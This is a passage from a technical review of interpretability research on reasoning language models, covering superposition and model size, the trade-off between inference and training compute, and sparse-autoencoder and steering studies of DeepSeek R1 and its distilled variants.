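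An SAE's encoder, however, multiplies by one matrix and then applies a cut-off instead of carrying out that search. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow almost as k², a far more demanding requirement. Shi and colleagues list the exact requirement for a linear map followed by a cut-off as an open problem, so theory doesn't yet establish how badly density would hurt the tool most researchers use.

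### Do features follow parameters or ability?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the intuition behind Kidd's worry. They suggested that a trained network might be doing the same thing as a much larger imaginary network with the same features but no interference between them. A smaller model of equal ability would then compress the same contents more tightly.

Some later evidence fits this. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in a toy network by changing how training treats the size of the weights. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition made smaller errors. When a network represents every feature, the average squared overlap between two feature directions is roughly one divided by the width, so halving the width doubles the interference. Liu and colleagues found about the same relationship in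 four families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They propose encouraging superposition so that small models can match large ones, which would improve efficiency but is what Kidd feared for interpretability. However, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and studied the matrix that produces the final scores, so the result may not carry over to the concepts that dictionaries are meant to find in a model's middle layers.

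It is also doubtful that two equally good models learn the same features. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, starts from an older finding that a transformer's performance depends on its total number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. A model can be twice as wide as another, with a quarter of the layers, and have the same number of parameters. If both learn the same features in total, each layer of the wide model has to hold four times as many, or twice as many per dimension. But how tightly a layer can pack features depends on how rarely they occur in the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the features differ or superposition is an incomplete theory of how models store them. This conclusion only follows if the narrow model already packs its features as tightly as the text allows. Otherwise, the wide model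 could pack them more tightly.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", offers a more direct test. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used SAEs to count about 28,700 live features in one layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with a width of 1,024. Given how rarely these features were active, the theory allows about 27 per dimension. A student of width 128 would therefore have room for 3,446 features and lose the other 88 per cent, starting with the least important.

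They then trained students of five widths, and the narrower ones did settle at larger errors. But simple classifiers could still read six broad concepts, such as whether a text was legal or in French, from the narrowest student almost as well as from the teacher. This suggests that small models drop rare, fine-grained features and keep the common ones. However, Sarkar and Deka did not train SAEs on the students, so the loss of those features is a prediction of the theory and was not observed directly. The count of 28,700 came from a dictionary with room for 32,768, so a larger dictionary might have found more. None of the students matched the teacher, not even the one of equal width, so the experiment does not compare models of equal ability.

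Other work on distillation points in different directions:

- *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared distilled image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same size. The distilled models were more accurate and used fewer features per image.
- *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) studied interactions, the joint effects of several parts of the input on a model's output. Distilled models relied on fewer of them than other students did, and shared more of them with the teacher.
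- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) distilled a deliberately sparse teacher into a dense student, and each student neuron had to absorb many of the teacher's features. Even so, 80 per cent of a typical teacher neuron's footprint fell on about 20 student neurons.

The results for images and interactions are mildly encouraging, since features are easier to recover when fewer are active at once, but they give little evidence about the total number stored. The sparse teacher is the clearest case of compression producing superposition, but researchers built that teacher to be unusually easy to interpret, so some increase in superposition was almost inevitable.

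The best evidence that the number of features depends on parameter count comes from research on factual knowledge. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) re-examined a test of 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Portugal to the specialities of obscure computer scientists. Among open models, scores track parameter count closely. Models released up to April 2026 recalled rare facts no better than 2023 models of the same size, though they were much better at tasks such as programming. Over the same years, developers trained models on more and more text for their size (Ruiloba Portilla, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, 2026). That extra training doesn't seem to have increased the number of rare facts stored per parameter.

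A model can store a fact as a combination of features, so facts and features don't correspond one to one. But rare concepts make up most of a very large dictionary. If a small reasoning model never learned them, its complete dictionary should be smaller, possibly by much more than the factor of 4.6 in the table. The small model could still have as many features for general skills as a larger one, packed more closely together.

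Kidd's two models also differ in how many forward passes they take to reach the same performance, and none of these experiments reproduce that difference. A distilled student is trained to match its teacher in a single pass. A reasoning model matches a larger one only after thousands of passes, and each pass has to handle just the next step. The reasoning model could need fewer features for that reason alone, but nobody has measured this. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues knew of no trained network for which anyone had reported the number of recoverable features per dimension, measured against a stated list of features. They also knew of no method that reduces superposition without reducing ability.

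### How much thinking replaces how much training

Kidd's premise was that a model can think longer instead of being bigger, and researchers have measured how far one can substitute for the other. In an early example, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method that combines a network's judgement of a position with a search through possible moves. A researcher can use computation to train the network or to search during play.

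Each tenfold increase in training let Jones cut the computation used in play to about a fifteenth with no loss of strength, until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected the same gain in strength to take much less computation during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position.

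Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that, across a wider range of systems, developers could cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses their estimate as a rule of thumb. Ord, citing the same work, notes that the gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

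Ruiloba Portilla later estimated from published test results for language models that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference. The token counts behind this estimate give a smaller factor of about 14. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for models trained with about 10²⁵.

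The figures 14 and 25 both refer to tokens, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, a standard guide to the best model size for a given training budget, a model trained with a tenth of the computation has about a third of the parameters. Generating fourteen times the tokens would then take about 4.5 times the computation. The exchange is therefore better for the developer than it looks from the token counts alone.

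The trade-off is worse for someone reading activations. The smaller model would have about 68 per cent of the width and 68 per cent of the layers, but 14 times as many tokens to examine. Applying a dictionary with the same number of latents to every layer for the whole answer would take between six and seven times as much computation as for the larger model. Even if the number of latents fell in proportion to the parameter count, it would take about twice as much. A dictionary could therefore take less computation to train on a model that thinks longer, but more to use.

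Trading model size for longer thinking also has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to extra tokens in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. OpenAI released its two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one had about nine times as much training. It scored higher on every test. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Longer thinking seems to replace size best on tasks that the small model can nearly do already.

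These figures are based on limited data. Training computation is only estimated for most closed models, and the tests focus heavily on science and mathematics. The rate also changes as methods improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, so an exchange that looks expensive now may not a year later.

### Long reasoning as training data

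In a comment under Kidd's post, the writer Gwern raised a different objection, that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually solves a hard problem, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model then needs less searching to solve similar problems. Gwern argued that searching harder with a fixed model helps immediately, but the gains soon level off, and further progress requires a model that is better at choosing where to search. Gwern gave the example of chess, which computers would have solved in the 1960s if examining more positions than a grandmaster were enough.

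On this view, data centres would fill up with long reasoning, but most customers would use smaller, cheaper models that developers had distilled from a very strong one and ran with little or no search. Gwern was openly guessing at OpenAI's plans, but if the guess was right, it weakens the hopeful half of Kidd's argument. The deployed model would do in a few forward passes what an earlier model had written out at length, so there would be less text to read and more of the computation would happen in the activations of a small, crowded network.

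Ord generalizes this by distinguishing inference at deployment, which a developer uses to answer a customer's question, from inference during training, which it uses to make data for another model. Companies may record both as "inference" in their accounts, but researchers have different things to study in each case. Extra inference at deployment adds tokens to each answer without changing the weights, while extra inference during training changes the weights through reasoning the user never sees.

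DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, shows how far the second process can go. An untrained network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search to choose better moves than it could pick unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. With the search switched off, the network still rated 3,055. Training on the search's moves had enabled it to play at a professional level by what Ord calls intuition, and a move chosen that way leaves no record of alternatives to inspect. But the search still added more than 2,000 points, so distillation had not made it redundant.

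Language models are a harder case, because developers can't check most answers as easily as the result of a game. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to train o3, and that xAI used roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. But in October 2025 Ord had seen no sign that a laboratory had made the full repeated cycle work for language models. In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla similarly concluded that the cycle had become practical because the cost of generating good reasoning had fallen sharply, but that it was impossible to tell from public data whether anyone was running it.

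### What happened to the size of frontier models

Leading American developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders estimate them. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also ran much faster. Erdil put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4o at around 200 billion, give or take a factor of two. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 400 billion.

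Erdil dates this reversal to 2023, before o1 existed. Demand had jumped after ChatGPT, and a developer with many customers saves money by training a smaller model on more text. Distillation helped small models keep up with larger ones. The Chinchilla rule had also replaced an older one that recommended larger networks. Inference scaling cannot have started the trend, but it added a reason to shrink models, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one costs less to run if it is small. Erdil did not expect the trend to last, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

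The trend in model size since then is clearest for open models, because their developers publish parameter counts. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, so R1 has the same 671 billion parameters. By spring 2026, the largest open models had more than a trillion parameters.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | estimate, Erdil |
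| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | estimate, Erdil |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | published |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | published |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | published |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 1.1 trillion | rough estimate, *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | rough estimate, *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |

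The two estimates for closed models in 2026 are very weak. They come from the test of rare facts, which originally put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the calculation had raised the scores of small models and that roughly a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3 to 8 trillion. The post presents the drop as proof that the method is fragile and does not claim that the new estimate is accurate.

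Two other figures could give the impression that models are shrinking or standing still. Ruiloba Portilla reports that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum is multiplied by 0.58 each year. The optimum rises with the square root of training computation, so if that computation triples each year, actual model size stays about the same. At the fivefold annual growth Ord gives for 2020 to 2024, models would grow by about 30 per cent a year. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) puts growth in the largest models at only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, but this is a consultancy's average over a period in which sizes seem to have risen, fallen and risen again.

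Total parameter count is also a poorer guide than it used to be to how much compute a dictionary needs. R1 and most other large open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of their weights. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and its residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, compared with 12,288 in the much smaller GPT-3. R1's d in the formula is therefore modest, but its n may be large, since *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that knowledge of rare facts follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token.

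This evidence suggests that developers added inference scaling to parameter scaling rather than replacing it. Kidd's prediction could still be right as Kidd stated it, because an equally capable model without long reasoning might have needed many trillions of parameters. But the models researchers have to interpret in 2026 are probably about as large as GPT-4 was, and they write much longer traces.

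## 2025: what dictionaries found inside reasoning models

Because DeepSeek had released R1's weights, researchers outside the company could apply dictionary methods to a strong reasoning model. They soon found latents that were active when the model expressed doubt about a result or changed its approach. They have had more trouble establishing whether those latents take part in the reasoning or only respond to words such as "wait", and whether the dictionaries that already existed for ordinary models would have revealed them too.

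### Goodfire's dictionaries for R1

In 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for R1, the first published for a reasoning model or for any model of that size. Goodfire trained one on R1's activations from its own collection of reasoning problems and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large dataset of mathematical reasoning. Both SAEs are at layer 37, according to Goodfire's model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*.

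These dictionaries are small. According to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics SAE has four latents for each of the 7,168 dimensions of the residual stream, or 28,672 in total, with 128 active on each token. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary had more than 500 times as many latents. By the rule of 12 operations per latent, dimension and token, training Goodfire's SAE takes about 2.5 billion operations per token, while running R1 takes about 74 billion, so most of the computation goes to running the model. Applying the finished dictionary to every token of a long trace would add less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to generate the trace. However, a dictionary with so few latents has room only for fairly common features.

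Goodfire later built faster software for collecting activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that the company collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open reasoning model.

The R1 dictionaries contained latents for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. Goodfire used some of the latents to steer R1 by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model wrote. R1 responded in two ways that the company had not seen in ordinary models.

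Steering failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this stock opening as part of the prompt. The activations give some support to this. Language models usually have a few tokens with abnormally strong activations at the start of a response, but in R1 these came towards the end of the stock opening.

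The other surprise was how R1 responded to very strong steering. If a researcher keeps strengthening a dog feature in an ordinary model, the text becomes increasingly about dogs and then stops making sense. With some R1 features, including one for answering quickly, stronger steering first returned the model to its original behaviour and then made its text incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning training teaches a model to detect when its internal state is confused and to correct course. If so, suppressing something like dishonesty by steering may be harder in reasoning models. But the company had not yet studied how often either effect occurs, or why.

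### Latents for doubt and reflection

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in a much smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B on R1's outputs. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 19 on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from R1's reasoning traces.

To find latents connected with reasoning, they started from words. They compared R1's traces with standard written solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that R1 used far more often and that suggest reflection or doubt. Each latent then received a score:

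score = (share of activity near these words) × H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere)

"Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the latent responds equally to all ten words, so a latent that responds only to "wait" scores low. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

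They also tested whether these latents affect behaviour, by steering with

x′ = x + γ · f_max · W

where W is the latent's direction, f_max is its strongest observed activation and γ is 2. Most of the latents they tested in full made the traces longer, by up to 20.5 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The best result was on AIME 2024, where one latent raised accuracy from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent.

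The effect on length is more convincing than the effect on accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the best latent's gain amounts to four more correct answers, and the others in the published results added one or two each. One of those latents shortened the traces. Galichin and colleagues had also chosen most of these latents in a first round of tests because they did well on MATH-500. In that round, only 9 of the 46 latents improved accuracy by at least half a point, while 8 reduced it, by up to 4 per cent.

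### The same model with and without its reasoning

Another approach is to compare the same model with and without written reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, forcing the model to leave its thinking section empty when it had to answer directly. They trained a separate SAE with 65,536 latents for each mode and looked at the 20 most active latents in each.

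With thinking on, one latent supplied 82 of the 100 strongest activations on easy problems and all 100 on hard ones. It was strongly active on intermediate calculations and on phrases such as "Wait, let's see". With thinking off, the leading latent responded mostly to mathematical notation and supplied 37 of the top 100 activations on easy problems, but also all 100 on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking relies on a few strongly active features regardless of difficulty, while direct answering draws on a broader and more variable set.

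That describes the easy problems better than the hard ones. It also refers to activation strength, not the number of active latents, because both SAEs ended training with exactly 20 active latents per token. The SAEs were trained separately, on 108 million and 65 million tokens, so some of the difference may come from the SAEs themselves.

When the researchers suppressed each of the top three latents in turn during thinking, the model's output grew by 107 to 454 per cent and became repetitive, and the model rarely or never put its final answer in the required box. The researchers interpret this as a sign that reasoning and formatting share the same features. But these are the most active latents in the layer, so suppressing any one of them is a large disturbance, and the damage might have little to do with reasoning in particular.

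In an earlier experiment, *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested whether chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's activations sparser and easier to interpret. They gave school mathematics problems to Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, two old models with no reasoning training. The prompt made activations sparser in both models, but much more so in the larger one. Only the larger model's latents became easier to describe in words, and copying 20 of them from a chain-of-thought run into an ordinary run made the correct answer more likely. In the smaller model, the same copying had erratic and often harmful effects.

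The experiment can't establish that written reasoning caused the improvement, which would have been good news for inference scaling. Chen and colleagues recorded activations only at layer 2 and at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The chain-of-thought prompt also contained three worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. The improvement in the descriptions was also small in absolute terms. In the larger model, the score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, rose from −0.013 to 0.056.

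### What reasoning training changes

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five distilled R1 models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and spent a larger share of them on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Both groups spent a similar share on plain deduction.

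In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether training had built new mechanisms for backtracking. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then took the average activation shortly before those points and subtracted the average over similar positions in general. The resulting steering vector worked best when the activations came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, roughly at the start of the previous sentence.

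Ward and colleagues then ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek had used to make the distilled one, and computed a second vector from its activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. They infer that the base model already represented something relevant, and that training connected this representation to a new behaviour.

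When the researchers multiplied the base model's vector by the matrix that produces the final token scores, it gave no significant boost to "wait" or "but", so the vector didn't work simply by making "wait" more likely. It is unclear what the vector represents. It was present throughout ordinary traces and did not reliably predict backtracking, so it is probably one of several causes. The experiment covered only one model. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, which is a warning for steering research in general. The extra hesitation that Cheng and colleagues saw after suppressing one of their latents could be a similar reaction to disturbance.

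Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a reasoning model's performance in a base model without changing any weights. To get a list of reasoning steps, they averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces and trained SAEs on the averages. The SAEs had only 5 to 50 latents, so that each latent acted as a category. Between 10 and 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well. For each category, they then searched for a vector that, when added to the base model, made it more likely to write what the reasoning model had written at such a step. They also trained one vector to capture the overall style of reasoning traces.

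In the combined system, the base model generates the text and the reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, the SAE identifies which kind of step the reasoning model's activations suggest, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model. It tries the vector at several strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability.

| Base model and reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
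|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |

On MATH-500, the system steered only 12 per cent of the tokens in the best case. Venhoff and colleagues took this as strong evidence that base models can already carry out the steps of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches them when to use each one.

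The paper's control experiments weaken the claim somewhat. With only the general style vector, Qwen2.5-32B reached 76.8 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the 21-point gain didn't depend on choosing the right step at the right time. Choosing steps at random, or replacing their vectors with random ones, gave about the same result. The specific vectors and their timing together account for the remaining gain of roughly seven points. The same base model scored 59.4 per cent in one comparison and 63.4 in another, so differences of a few points call for caution. The reasoning model also helps choose the tokens, so it contributes more than timing.

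The type of training may matter too. Steering Qwen2.5-32B closed 91 per cent of the gap to QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but only 57 per cent of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from R1's outputs. The order was reversed on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, though the base model was less than four points behind there. Other work gives clearer signs of a difference. Hu and colleagues describe in their survey a study in which distillation and other training on worked examples produced many new attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. They also report that a base model catches up with the version trained by reinforcement learning if it gets enough attempts at a problem, though another team found solutions that only the trained version produced.

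*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* supports the idea that timing matters. It compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model word by word and found that about 8 per cent of the words accounted for most of the gap between them. These words tended to come early, in the text that sets the approach to the problem.

### Can researchers reuse old dictionaries?

If reasoning training mostly reuses what a model already has, a dictionary trained on the base model should still work on the reasoning version, and researchers would only need to study when its latents activate. Galichin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with web text and then adapting it in stages. At each stage, they counted each of their 46 reasoning latents as present if some latent in the dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

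| Dictionary | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|
| Base model, web text | 0% |
| Reasoning model, web text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning traces (adapted to the traces first) | 60% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning traces (adapted to the model first) | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of these features appear only after reasoning training. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the same base model, which seems to contradict this, but a model can contain a direction that its dictionary lacks. An SAE is trained to reduce its error, so a direction that matters little for web text may not get a latent. Training may also rotate a direction, and Ward and colleagues' two vectors, with a similarity of 0.74, would only just have passed the test. The method overlooks many features, since even the final dictionaries missed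 40 per cent or more of the latents that had come from that same reasoning model.

The choice of R1-Distill-Llama-8B for the experiment also matters. Venhoff and colleagues' steering recovered the smallest share of the gap on MATH-500 for this model, so distillation may have added unusually much to it. Old dictionaries might do better on a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, but these experiments don't test that.

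The evidence so far favours adapting an old dictionary over using it unchanged, though adaptation only modestly reduces the number of training tokens needed. Each stage took 30 per cent of the tokens needed to train an SAE from scratch, so two stages took 60 per cent and recovered between half and three-fifths of the latents. Google DeepMind adapted dictionaries in the same way for the chat versions of Gemma 3, but that may have been an easier case, since chat training changes a model's text less than reasoning training does.

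Another way to save effort is to learn only what reasoning training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains a sparse network to approximate the difference in what the MLP layers compute before and after this training, which gives researchers a list of changes instead of a complete new dictionary. Suppressing some of the features on this list shortened the reasoning model's responses with only a slight loss of accuracy, so at least some of what training adds makes traces longer without doing much to solve the problem. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that reflection during a run mostly confirms the answer the model already has.

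### Reasoning, or only the word "wait"?

All of this depends on whether researchers can recognise a reasoning feature. The usual method is to look for latents that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. But reasoning text also has its own vocabulary, so this method would also select a latent that only detects the word "wait".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse autoencoders are biased towards latents of this kind. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has a fixed direction that accompanies a recurring word and a second part that varies with the content and is spread over many directions. With an idealised dictionary, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the activation's magnitude along each direction and sets any magnitude smaller than that amount to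 zero.

Suppose the word's part and the varying part each have length 1, the varying part is spread over 100 directions, and the SAE's penalty subtracts 0.2 from each reading. The word's direction keeps a reading of 0.8. The varying part has a typical reading of 0.1 in each direction, so nearly all of its readings become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most about 5 per cent of the varying part's squared length survives on average. As the reasoning becomes more varied, the SAE discards more of it but still keeps the word.

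They then tested real dictionaries from six open models, including the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They found the words or short phrases that activated each latent most, inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning, and measured the latent's activation again. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents responded.

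That range includes small effects. In Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the insertions had a large effect on 46 of the 100 latents selected with mathematical traces and a smaller effect on another 31. Among the latents selected with general questions, they had a large effect on 25 and a smaller effect on another 34. Ma and colleagues selected their own latents, so the 46 with a large effect are not the same 46 that Galichin and colleagues had checked by hand.

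For 248 of the latents that had not responded, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. It guessed what each latent detected, wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it would not activate. The model had up to ten rounds and received measurements of each attempt. It succeeded against every latent. Many latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of a textbook problem. In a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B, strengthening the top three latents never improved accuracy on two benchmarks and sometimes reduced it sharply, in the worst case from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent.

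This is strong evidence against calling a latent a "reasoning feature" because of a difference in activity, but it doesn't rule out that dictionaries capture something about reasoning. Ma and colleagues require a single latent to respond to reasoning in any wording and to nothing else, and a latent for one particular kind of step might fail that test. They accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or mixed with cues in the same latent. Most of their models were not reasoning models, and all of them were reading text from existing datasets. A model may not reason when it reads someone else's solution.

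This criticism weakens the labels more than the steering results. Adding Galichin and colleagues' directions lengthens traces, and Ward and colleagues' vector causes backtracking without directly making "wait" more likely. But a direction that makes a model hesitate can be useful for controlling the length of an answer even if researchers learn very little from it about how the model found that answer.

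### Short training texts and long traces

Ma and colleagues also cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens, the same length that OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary. Their tests therefore could not have revealed a latent that tracked something over thousands of tokens. Most dictionaries for reasoning models have a milder form of the same problem. Galichin and colleagues trained theirs on stretches of 1,024 tokens, as did Cheng and colleagues, but the traces that Galichin and colleagues' model wrote for AIME problems averaged about 12,400 tokens.

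Sequence length matters because an activation depends on all the earlier tokens that attention can reach. If a model derives a value at token 2,000, rejects it at token 7,000 and returns to it at token 11,000, a training sample with only the last 1,024 tokens omits both the derivation and the rejection. When the model processes that sample, its residual stream can't represent the value as a previously rejected result the way it would in the full run, so an SAE can't learn that feature from the sample.

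Adding web text to a dictionary's training data also makes events in reasoning traces rarer, so the dictionary may miss them. If the link between frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet carries over, a dictionary with 65,000 live latents will tend to miss anything rarer than about once in 65,000 tokens. An event that happens once in each 12,400-token trace is well above that threshold when the training data consists only of such traces. If traces make up only 1 per cent of the data, the event happens once in 1.24 million tokens and the dictionary will probably miss it.

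Open dictionaries for reasoning models differ in their training text. EleutherAI trained SAEs for the smallest distilled R1 model on educational web pages. *Llama Scope R1*, hosted on Neuronpedia, includes dictionaries that Fudan University's OpenMOSS team trained for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One used 400 million tokens of web text and 400 million of mathematical reasoning, and another used 800 million tokens of reasoning alone. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that the web-text dictionaries will lack many latents that matter in a reasoning trace. But their experiment varied only the type of text and kept the 1,024-token windows throughout, so it did not measure how much is lost by using such short windows.

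Short excerpts also limit what the labels can capture. Neuronpedia uses 128-token prompts to show what activates a latent in the reasoning-only dictionary. If a latent responds to a contradiction with something 5,000 tokens earlier, neither a person nor a labelling model can discover that from such an excerpt. They will see only the nearby words and may well conclude that the latent detects the word "wait".

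## 2025 to 2026: methods for reasoning traces thousands of tokens long

A dictionary describes a model's activations one token at a time. But a reasoning model reaches its answer over thousands of tokens, and researchers often have questions about the whole trace, such as which step made the model change its answer. From mid-2025, several groups began to study the trace itself, mostly by restarting the model partway through and recording the answer it reached.

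### Why methods for a single forward pass fit badly

Within one forward pass, every activation is computed from earlier ones by fixed arithmetic, so a researcher can change one, run the remaining layers and measure the whole effect on the next token. Over a long trace, a change can affect later passes in two ways. If a researcher switches off a feature at token 500, it is no longer available to later passes through attention. The model may also write a different word, which changes the text that every later pass receives. Keeping the original text fixed leaves out the effects of changed words, but if the model continues freely, its new trace may no longer correspond to the original.

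The comparison is harder because software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If switching off the feature lowers the probability of "Alternatively" from 40 to 30 per cent, one run with the feature and one without it will reveal almost nothing. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is inadequate evidence about cause and effect because it is one of many the model could have written for the same prompt, and that researchers should study the distribution of those traces.

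The amount of data is another obstacle. With 61 layers, 7,168 dimensions and 2 bytes per number, R1 produces about 0.87 megabytes of residual stream activations per token. That adds up to 26 gigabytes for a trace of 30,000 tokens, compared with roughly 120 kilobytes for the text itself. Attention weights grow faster with trace length, because each layer has many attention heads and each head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A trace of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs.

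These limits affect which traces researchers examine. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) capped its traces at 16,384 tokens. For most of its models, it analysed at most four traces per question and left out any that exhausted the computer's memory. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) left out the 19 per cent of reasoning traces that had more than 600 steps. The longest traces probably come from the hardest problems, so such studies underrepresent the cases where inference scaling matters most.

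### Sentences as the unit

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) proposed analysing traces sentence by sentence, because a single token rarely expresses a whole step and a paragraph may combine several. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

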